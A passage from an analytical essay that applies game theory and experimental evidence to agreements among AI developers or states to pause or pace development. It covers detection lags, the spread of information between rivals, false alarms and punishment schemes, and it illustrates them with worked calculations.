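Gan's assumption that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader may matter more. In the same simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and meets no response for 36 months still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the highest level of capability first, at month 39.6. The time the follower needs to overtake the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If all that counts is reaching the highest level first, this follower has little reason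 to cheat.

The basic threshold applies to companies whenever inspectors can find a violation before the violator benefits from it. The effect of growing computing capacity also applies, since a company that pauses its research may keep buying chips. If rival developers are more closely matched than Gan's leader and follower, the shorter windows for near-equals apply too.

The payoffs carry over less well to companies. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperating, and 0.9 of that comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. A company that cares only about its own profits may ignore much of that risk. If we set all the catastrophe probabilities in Gan's payoff formulas to zero and change nothing else, the pause is worth 2.8, a race 2.2 and a breakout 4.2. The required detection probability rises from 32 to 70 percent, and the gain from cooperating falls to 0.6, which is too little to justify the monitoring.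 This is only an illustration, but it suggests that companies left to themselves would need much more inspection than governments that take the danger seriously.

On the other hand, a government can force a company to accept inspectors, which nobody can easily do to a great power. The limit set by voluntary participation then disappears, and the state can add its own penalty. In Gan's original example, a fine worth 1.0 would reduce the required detection probability from 32 to 22 percent. Companies also deal with one another repeatedly, whereas the game covers a single round of decisions. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier.

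### Inspections and secrets

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. A rival's inspectors may also learn things unrelated to compliance, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the costs of arming and war.

In one model, a state may arm in secret while another state monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, and it would never have to be perfect. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

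Their starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. An inspection thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown the Americans how he was guarded. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Outsiders would likewise find it hard to tell whether a developer that turns inspectors away is hiding a violation or protecting a trade secret.

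Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, and checking them would have required inspections that Britain feared would expose how poorly it was armed. A large AI data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but from the outside a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work.

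The computers that inspectors would examine may also hold a company's secrets, including its models, training methods and customer data. A leak could undermine the agreement in Gan's terms, because a follower that learns more from the leader catches up sooner and leaves less time to respond. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools that make an agreement easier to verify can also make espionage easier.

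Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many ideal technical methods for verifying such agreements are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. They add that the methods could also be used to regulate companies domestically. But Coe and Vaynman would expect a wary rival to refuse physical access.

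*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) tries to reduce what inspectors learn. It describes more than 20 mechanisms, in six layers, for checking compliance while protecting company secrets, state secrets and personal data. It also lists open research problems, so the approach is still unfinished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies more on institutions. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and an international agency would have to protect the commercial secrets it learned. The draft also borrows a rule from Cold War treaties that neither side may interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

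A neutral agency works only if both sides trust it, and states have some reason for doubt, since the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Companies may find a trusted inspector more easily than states do, because they can use a regulator or an auditor that does not compete with them, though an auditor that serves several developers would have to keep each one's secrets from the others.

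The most encouraging precedent may be the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, it later settled for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but they judged the chance of detection high enough to deter cheating. If a detection probability well below certainty can deter AI developers too, inspectors could stay out of the most sensitive parts of a company.

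## The case that stakes and speed decide

Gan's model starts from two states that would both rather pause than race, but AI developers may not share that preference. They may prefer to race if they think a disaster is unlikely, even when each can see everything the other does, and they may hold back with hardly any monitoring if they think one is very likely. Between these extremes, cooperation can depend on how soon each developer learns what the other is doing, much as a finding in Gan's model had to arrive within the response window. But monitoring may also reveal information about rivals that can make a race more dangerous.

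### When information adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

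Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team can take some precautions and still win, but only as many as its lead allows. If it leads the second team by Δ, its safety level in equilibrium is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so the winner takes almost no precautions when the top two teams are nearly level. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, can't tell a close race from an easy one, and all choose the same intermediate level of safety, or full safety if μ is large enough.

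For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster (own calculation):

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable both are.

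Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the danger. They model states racing to adopt a powerful and dangerous military technology. States may discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

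These results are about knowing rivals' capabilities, whereas monitoring an agreement is about knowing whether they have kept to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond, so information cannot deter anyone. In practice, though, it is hard to check whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without learning how capable its models are. If two close rivals learn this about each other and cannot punish a breach, monitoring could leave them worse off.

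### Racing and pacing under a shared risk

Fudenberg and Koh allow rivals to respond. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm rises above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters happen. It can rise with that firm's distance above the threshold, but the examples here keep it constant.

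A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If both firms race, profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, which means moving along the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1−g)(α−β) to the growth of profits and exposes both firms to the hazard λ. With a constant hazard, both firms prefer racing if

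λ < (1−g)(α−β).

No amount of monitoring can sustain pacing in this case, because a firm that races gets at least P, the payoff when both race, whatever its rival does, and P is larger than R, the payoff when both pace.

The other extreme is a firm that races while its rival never stops pacing. The firm's profits grow faster by (1−g)α, since the rival's progress no longer offsets any of the gain. If λ exceeds (1−g)α, racing is unprofitable even for a firm that is certain to escape detection.

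Between these two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the firms can see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead and considers waiting for the other to catch up. If the follower will race regardless, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. If the follower will start pacing once it has caught up, the same wait leads to permanently safe development. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do later, and monitoring past conduct cannot fully settle that question.

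An agreement to pace is easier to sustain if it begins before capabilities have moved far ahead of safety. Even under the pacing strategy, a leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and exposure to risk.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version of the game in which a fixed detection lag L separates building a model from releasing it. Until its release, the model is secret and affects neither profits nor risk.

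Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly begins to race. Its rival notices nothing for a time L and keeps pacing. It then discovers the breach and races too, but by now the first firm has a lead of (1−g)L. Both are moving at full speed, so the rival can never close the gap. With a discount rate r, this deviation is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r−α+βg+λ)s) ds + e^(β(1−g)L) ∫ₗ^∞ e^(−(r−α+β+λ)s) ds,

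where the second integral starts at L. The first term covers the time before discovery and the second the race that follows. The factor e^(β(1−g)L) is the lasting benefit of the lead. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)), and the longest tolerable lag, L*, makes the two values equal.

With a constant hazard, there are three possible results:

- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
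- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium as long as L is no longer than L*.
- If λ is at least (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

In the middle range, grim trigger sustains pacing by punishing a discovered breach with a permanent race. The threat is credible because a firm that slowed down after discovering a breach would lose more in profit than it gained from lower risk. Above the middle range, each firm paces regardless of what it learns about the other.

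To see how long L* might be, take α = 1, β = 0.6, g = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The lower and upper limits on λ are then 0.2 and 0.5, and solving for the lag between them gives

L* = −ln[1 − ((λ−0.2)/0.3)²] / (λ−0.2).

| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster per period above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 18% or less | none |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.18 |
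| 0.4 | 33% | 2.94 |
| 0.45 | 36% | 4.74 |
| 0.5 or more | 39% or more | any |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not estimates of the industry. If a period is a year, firms that face a hazard of 0.25 must learn of a secret race within about seven months. At a hazard of 0.4, they can wait almost three years. Firms that fear disaster more can tolerate slower monitoring, because a secret race endangers the firm that starts it as well as its rival.

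The hazards in the table are very high, partly because the example makes speed so profitable. If α, β and r were all ten times smaller, the limits on λ would be 0.02 and 0.05, and the tolerable lags would be ten times longer. The outcome depends on the size of the risk relative to the profits from speed. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Firms that gave some weight to the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

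The tolerable lag also depends on patience and the speed of safety progress. At a hazard of 0.3, doubling the discount rate to 1 shortens the lag from 1.18 to 0.48. Raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens it to 2.78. So an agreement might survive without faster access for inspectors if the firms put more effort into safety research.

In this model, both firms face the same known hazard, but real developers disagree about the danger. If one firm put the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.25, the less worried firm would be tempted to race at any lag above 0.56, so monitoring would have to be fast enough to deter that firm. The model also leaves out the possibility that a secret AI system speeds up its owner's research. The hidden lead could then grow faster than the formula allows, which would shorten the tolerable lag.

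Mutual defection is also an equilibrium here, as in the simple repeated game, and it remains one at every level of risk and no matter how short the lag is. But for this version Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium that does not require every threat to be credible.

### Letting a rival see that you have stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies monitoring that lets a firm show its rival that it has stopped, rather than monitoring that exposes a firm that speeds up.

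Two firms advance at the same speed until each makes an irreversible decision to stop. Disaster can strike only while at least one is still developing. Once both have stopped, they keep earning profits from the technology they have. When the hazard exceeds the growth in profit that a firm gets from its own progress, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

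Now suppose the news that one firm has stopped takes a random time to arrive, with an average delay of 1/ω, where the detection rate ω measures the speed of monitoring. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the risk its rival creates. If the delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

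For a constant hazard, and with profits that depend on capability as before, ω must exceed

rα / (λ − α + β)

to rule out this outcome. Fudenberg and Koh use the values r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1. The minimum detection rate is then 1/15, so the average delay must be shorter than 15 periods. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, an average delay of up to 35 periods would be short enough. Greater danger again makes slow monitoring more tolerable.

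Above the minimum rate, the firms in this example always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second. The firm that stops second gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. This lead is worth less when news travels faster, with a value roughly proportional to 1/ω. Holding out for it adds to both firms' risk at a steady rate, so neither will hold out for long when the lead is small.

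Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot beyond the point where firms would stop under perfect monitoring is at most of order 1/ω when monitoring is fast enough, so halving the average delay roughly halves this bound. Faster monitoring therefore remains useful above the minimum rate, because it brings the final level of technology closer to the point where both firms want to stop.

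### Trust and the speed of monitoring

The picture changes if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. *Racing to Ruin* measures trust by the odds that the rival is the kind of firm that would stop if the other did. Odds of 0.09, for example, mean a probability of about 8 percent. The model has three zones of trust:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together immediately, and another in which nobody ever stops.
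- With high trust, a willing firm may stop first. The chance that two willing firms race forever is no more than the square of the ratio between the boundary of this zone and the actual odds.

Faster monitoring moves the boundaries of these zones in opposite directions. The payoffs in the next table show why. They come from applying the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* to odds of 0.09 and the same values of r, α, β and λ as before (own calculation, per unit of current profit).

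| Detection rate ω | Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

Suppose the firms agree to stop on a certain date. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped may go on risking disaster long after the rival did, so it does better to stop as agreed. When the average delay falls to 1.25 periods, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. But both firms reason the same way, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is not yet worthwhile either, because it earns 1.03 while racing earns 1.18. At this delay, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.

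With an average delay of 0.4 periods, stopping first earns more than racing forever, because a willing rival will learn of the stop and follow before much harm is done. Fudenberg and Koh find that the agreement to stop together fails at a detection rate of about 0.43 (an average delay of 2.3 periods), and that stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 1.79 (0.56 periods). A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy cooperation that a larger improvement would partly restore, with one firm stopping first and the other following.

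This restored cooperation is not very secure. At odds of 0.09 and a detection rate of 2.5, the formula gives a probability of at most 75 percent that two willing firms race forever. Even instant monitoring would lower this upper bound only to 30 percent, so faster monitoring can't fully make up for a lack of trust.

With the values used here, faster monitoring has this harmful effect, eliminating every equilibrium that involves stopping, only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 percent. That range is narrow and implies very little trust, but other payoffs would give a different range. The effect is worth taking seriously wherever developers promise to stop on the same day and each can quickly check whether the other has done so.

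Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after both firms have stopped, for example because existing systems remain unsafe. The firms' restraint then depends on how fast the risk grows with further development. A severe but constant risk won't stop them, since they face it either way. A higher background risk can even prolong the race, because it leaves them with less of a future to protect. Fear therefore doesn't always make restraint easier. It does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because, if a firm waits, safety research eventually catches up.

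### People in a laboratory race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han allows a rough test of whether higher stakes lead to more restraint. It does not test the speed of monitoring, because participants always saw their opponent's previous choice, earnings, risk and position in the race.

Online participants played the part of companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The payoffs for the round, with the player's own payoff first, were:

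| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

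From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned only the comparison between the two higher levels, which showed no effect. They added the 10 percent condition later. Its difference from the others was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was not significant in regressions that accounted for how each race had developed.

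The rules may explain why stakes mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright, with a 6.7 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk is 60 percent and a 10 percent chance when it is 90 percent. That player's expected earnings are about 103 and 99 respectively (own calculation), so raising the maximum risk hardly reduced the incentive to make one unsafe choice.

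Players' tendency to answer defection with defection was stronger. In a regression without interactions between the variables, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, those further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, but this was significant only when the regression included first-round choices. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

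Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a simplified version of the game with four strategies. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safely and then copy the opponent. At the two lower levels, the equilibrium strategies started with an unsafe choice. This agrees with the theory that high enough stakes favour restraint, but the participants were no safer at 90 percent than at 60. The comparison with AI developers is limited because a setback in the game harmed only the player who suffered it, while Fudenberg and Koh consider a disaster that harms both firms.

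### Shortening the lag

If slow detection is the problem, developers can agree to reveal their progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, independent experts who follow a developer's research from the inside. They name METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, as an example. In their model, rivals could then discover a breach before a release, so a secret race would bring a smaller lead.

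In the example with a hazard of 0.25, suppose a period is one year and developers release models ten months after building them. Pacing then fails because the lag is 0.83 periods, longer than the tolerable 0.56. An evaluator who reported any breach within three months would cut the lag to 0.25 periods, and pacing could be an equilibrium again. This assumes that the evaluator sees all the relevant work and reports promptly, but reporting lags can be long in practice.

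Evaluators make the most difference to developers that take the danger seriously but are still tempted by a secret lead. If the hazard is below 0.2, both firms in the example would rather race, and learning about each other sooner wouldn't change that. If it is 0.5 or more, pacing is already possible without evaluators.

It also matters what evaluators tell a developer's rivals. If the rivals had no agreement, or no way to enforce one, a full account of the developer's capabilities could produce the close and dangerous race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. But the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model only requires each firm to know whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. An evaluator could report just that, promptly and for every developer in the agreement, and keep the details of their AI systems confidential.

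## What false alarms do to the threshold

The simple threshold, Gan's pause and the race with a detection lag all assume that a finding against a developer is correct, but real evidence is rarely that reliable. A developer that ran every promised test can still release a model that does harm, and a more efficient training method can look from outside like a secret speed-up. Rivals that punish on such evidence will sometimes punish a developer that kept its word. This is a bigger problem for visible reputation than for inspection, because accidents and press reports can be interpreted in several ways, whereas inspectors, though they also make mistakes, can ask for the test logs.

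### Adding false alarms to the formula

The false alarm rate f is the chance, per period, of a finding against a developer that cooperated. As before, a finding starts a permanent punishment in which both developers defect. The calculation follows one developer and leaves out false alarms about its rivals, which become more frequent as the number of developers grows.

Let V be the value of cooperating forever. The developer earns R today. From the next period on, it is back in the same position with probability 1−f, and otherwise it earns P forever:

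V = R + δ[(1−f)V + fP/(1−δ)].

Solving for V and subtracting the value of permanent punishment gives what a cooperating developer stands to lose:

V − P/(1−δ) = (R−P)/(1−δ+δf).

A developer that defects once gains T−R today and raises its chance of punishment from f to q. It is better off cooperating if

T−R ≤ δ(q−f)(R−P)/(1−δ+δf),

which rearranges into the new threshold:

**q ≥ f + (T−R)(1−δ+δf) / (δ(R−P)).**

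The false alarm rate f appears in the threshold twice. The first f reflects that only the difference between q and f deters defection, since a developer that expects punishment whatever it does may as well defect. The second reflects that false alarms make cooperation less valuable, so a developer has less to lose. The next table uses the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and δ = 0.9. Its last column converts V into an equivalent constant payoff per period (own calculation).

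| False alarm rate f | Required detection probability q | Value of cooperating, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 2.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.71 |

A false alarm rate (f) of 5 percent nearly doubles the required detection probability and removes almost a third of what the developers gain from cooperating. At that rate, the chance that a false alarm ends cooperation within ten periods is 40 percent. Once f exceeds 0.44, even certain detection cannot sustain cooperation.

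The threshold can also be written as

q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R)/(δ(R−P)) + f(T−P)/(R−P).

The first term is the old threshold, which shrinks towards zero as developers become more patient. The second term doesn't depend on δ, so with these payoffs each percentage point of false alarms adds two percentage points to the required q, however patient the developers are. Under this punishment, greater patience can even reduce the value of cooperating. At f = 0.05, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers that value from 2.38 to 1.34 per period, because a mistaken punishment will eventually come and a more patient developer cares more about the periods after it.

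False alarms do less damage in Gan's one-round pause than in a repeated game, where the risk returns every period. Suppose a complying state faces a 10 percent chance of a false finding within the response window, and that its rival resumes development if this happens. With Gan's payoffs, the required detection probability rises from 32 to 39 percent, and each state's gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.35 (own calculation).

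### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Developers would not avoid this waste by excusing every finding they believe to be a mistake. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows why, using a cartel whose members have agreed to limit their output. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak.

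In their equilibrium, the firms limit output as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it falls below that level, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then limit output again. This threat keeps every firm from cheating, so every low price is due to weak demand. The firms can work this out, but they must start the price war anyway, because every firm would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

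For AI developers, this means that a serious incident may need to have consequences even when the others believe that the developer kept to the agreement. How severe these should be depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that punishment lasts N periods, after which cooperation resumes. With f = 0.05 and the other values unchanged, the requirements are as follows (own calculation):

| Length of punishment | Required q | Value of cooperating, per period |
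|---|---|---|
| 1 period | no q suffices | – |
| 2 periods | 0.68 | 2.84 |
| 3 periods | 0.51 | 2.78 |
| 5 periods | 0.37 | 2.69 |
| 10 periods | 0.27 | 2.55 |
| permanent | 0.21 | 2.38 |

Short punishments waste less cooperation but also deter less, so they require better detection. This gives developers a reason to improve monitoring beyond the minimum, whereas in the simple model any q above the threshold was as good as any other. For example, a group that raised q from 0.21 to 0.51 could replace permanent punishment with a three-period one.

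Another way to soften punishment is to act on only some findings, chosen by a public lottery. If developers punish just often enough to deter defection, the value of cooperating per period works out as

R − (T−R)/(q/f − 1).

The scheme's value depends on the ratio q/f, which is how many times more likely a finding is after a defection than after cooperation. With the payoffs used here, the value is 2.78 at a ratio of 10 and 2.50 at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 2, the gain from cooperating disappears. Once developers are patient enough to use the scheme, more patience does not raise its value. They can punish less often, but each punishment reduces their payoff by correspondingly more.

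An inspector can therefore be useful without catching any extra violations. Suppose the public record produces a finding after half of all defections and a tenth of all periods of cooperation, a ratio of 5. An inspector then checks each finding before anyone acts on it, confirming 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The detection probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but the false alarm rate falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The ratio rises to 40, and the value of cooperation rises from 2.50 to 2.95 per period. The example assumes that the inspector's errors are independent of those in the public record. If both relied on the same misleading document, the check would achieve much less.

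In all these schemes, the punishment is for everybody to defect, which hurts the accuser as well as the accused. When the evidence points to a particular developer, the others can instead take part of its gains, for example by requiring it to compensate them. A false alarm then hurts the accused developer but does little harm to the group. The citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels made such payments through sales between firms, according to research that Aoyagi and colleagues cite. AI developers would need a legal way to do the same, and an accused developer would have to prefer paying to leaving the agreement.

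### How far patience can replace accuracy

The general limit proved by Sugaya and Wolitzky sets the gain from a deviation against patience, detectability and the variance of payoffs. They measure detectability with a standard statistical distance, the chi-squared divergence. For each possible signal, one takes the difference between its probability under cooperation and under defection, squares it, divides by the probability under cooperation, and adds up the results. When the only signals are "finding" and "no finding", this comes to

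(q−f)² / (f(1−f)).

In this formula, detectability depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. At q = 0.21 and f = 0.05, detectability is 0.54. Cutting f to 0.01 raises it to about 4.0. Monitors who left f at 0.05 would have to catch more defections, raising q to 0.49, to get the same improvement.

This measure appears in the limit because of how incentives work under noise. A developer's future payoffs must depend on the signals, or it has no reason to cooperate. If the signals say little about its conduct, payoffs must swing widely from one signal to another to create the same incentive. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the variance of future payoffs must be at least

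[(1−δ)/δ × deviation gain]² / detectability,

so halving detectability doubles the necessary variance. But payoffs can only vary so much, since no punishment is worse than P forever and no reward is unlimited. Patience relaxes this constraint by making a given swing in future payoffs count for more.

One of their examples shows how patience trades off against monitoring accuracy. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a public signal about each player is correct with probability π. At δ = 0.9, their limit rules out any mutual cooperation if π is below about 55 percent. At δ = 0.99, the figure is about 52 percent (own calculation from their formula). So when impatience, 1−δ, falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the required margin above 50 percent accuracy falls only to about a third, from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6.

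Meeting these minimum requirements does not guarantee cooperation. For a version of the example with very short periods, Sugaya and Wolitzky also calculate a level of detectability that is sufficient. For players to get 90 percent of the full cooperative payoff, detectability must be at least 2 times 1−δ, and about 340 times is enough. Because this gap is so wide, we can use the theory to predict whether a change in monitoring will help or hurt cooperation, but it is a poor guide to the exact level of monitoring that developers need.

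A folk theorem holds, under some conditions, for games in which each player's conduct has its own public signal. As long as the signal contains some information, a high enough discount factor δ makes up for its weakness. But developers can't choose δ. If a rival's lead could end the game within a few years, δ can only be so high, and if that isn't enough to sustain cooperation, only better evidence will help. Reviewing conduct more often doesn't solve this, because a shorter period raises δ but also produces less evidence per review.

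### Noisy evidence in the laboratory

The theory of joint punishment predicts a threshold beyond which the evidence is too poor to sustain any cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) tested this prediction in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* with 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended with probability 0.1 after each round. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15.

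In most versions, the players saw a numerical signal instead of each other's choices. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The signal included a random error, and the researchers varied the error's average size, β, from 0 to 10. They also ran one version with no signal and another in which players could see each other's choices but met a new partner every round.

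The next table shows the results, leaving out the first two games of each session. A score of 1 means both players always cooperated, and 0 means both always defected. The middle column gives the highest score that self-interested players could reach in theory using symmetric strategies.

| Version | Theoretical maximum | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
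| β = 4 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| β = 10 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

In theory, the maximum declines to about 0.24 as β approaches 5.5, then drops straight to zero (own calculation from their formulas). At β = 10, no amount of patience would help, because a low number is at most 1.22 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, and these payoffs require a ratio above (28−16)/(25−16), or 1.33.

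The actual scores declined but did not collapse. The largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.47, came where the theory predicts a collapse, but noise also increased most at that step, so the drop is weak evidence of a threshold. Players' opening moves are better evidence. By the last game, 85 percent of participants cooperated in the first round of the three versions where cooperation was possible in theory, with no significant difference among those versions, compared with 41 percent in the other three. So the decision to try cooperating responded to something like a threshold, while the amount of cooperation that followed fell more gradually.

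A little noise can leave cooperation unchanged or even increase it. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, with 206 participants at New York University, players who saw each other's actions perfectly cooperated in 46 percent of all rounds in the last four games. Players who saw public signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time cooperated significantly more, in 58 percent of rounds. With equally noisy private signals, the rate was again 46 percent.

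When two players cooperated under public monitoring, each round had a 19 percent chance of a false alarm about one or the other. If both had used grim trigger, they would have kept only 37 percent of the gain from cooperating. Very few participants seem to have used it. Its share of strategies, estimated from their choices, fell from 12 percent under perfect monitoring to about 4 percent under public monitoring and 1 percent under private monitoring. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal, participants cooperated again 41 percent of the time when the signal was certain to be true, but 55 percent when it was public and might be false.

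With noisy signals, some participants appeared to keep a running score of the other player. The score rose by one after a good signal and fell by one after a bad one, within limits, and they cooperated as long as it wasn't negative. This strategy accounted for about 11 percent of play under public monitoring and 20 percent under private monitoring, but none under perfect monitoring. Reputation might work similarly for AI developers, where one bad report hurts a company with a good record less than one with a poor record. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that such changes in strategy reduce the harm that noise does.

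Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had already found something similar in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) when the noise affected the actions themselves, so that a player who meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. In games where cooperation was an equilibrium, successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

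If a player always excuses the first offence, that leniency encourages others to commit one. Leniency is less necessary when players have better evidence about each other's intentions. In a later experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber kept the accidental defections but let players see what the other had meant to do. Cooperation returned to about the level of games without noise, and most participants responded only to the intention. An AI developer's internal messages and test plans might similarly show whether it skipped a test on purpose or missed it by mistake, but the public record seldom contains them.

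Noise also complicates the case for fast responses. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, where news of a breach may be late but is never wrong, a shorter lag makes pacing easier to sustain. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long participants in a market game had to wait before they could change their output. Reacting quickly should reduce the gain from cheating, but it can also mean punishing on too few signals. They found that the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared when price information was noisy. An agreement among developers could have evaluators report a suspected breach at once and rivals wait for confirmation before they speed up, though the wait would have to fit within the response window.

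### From students to companies

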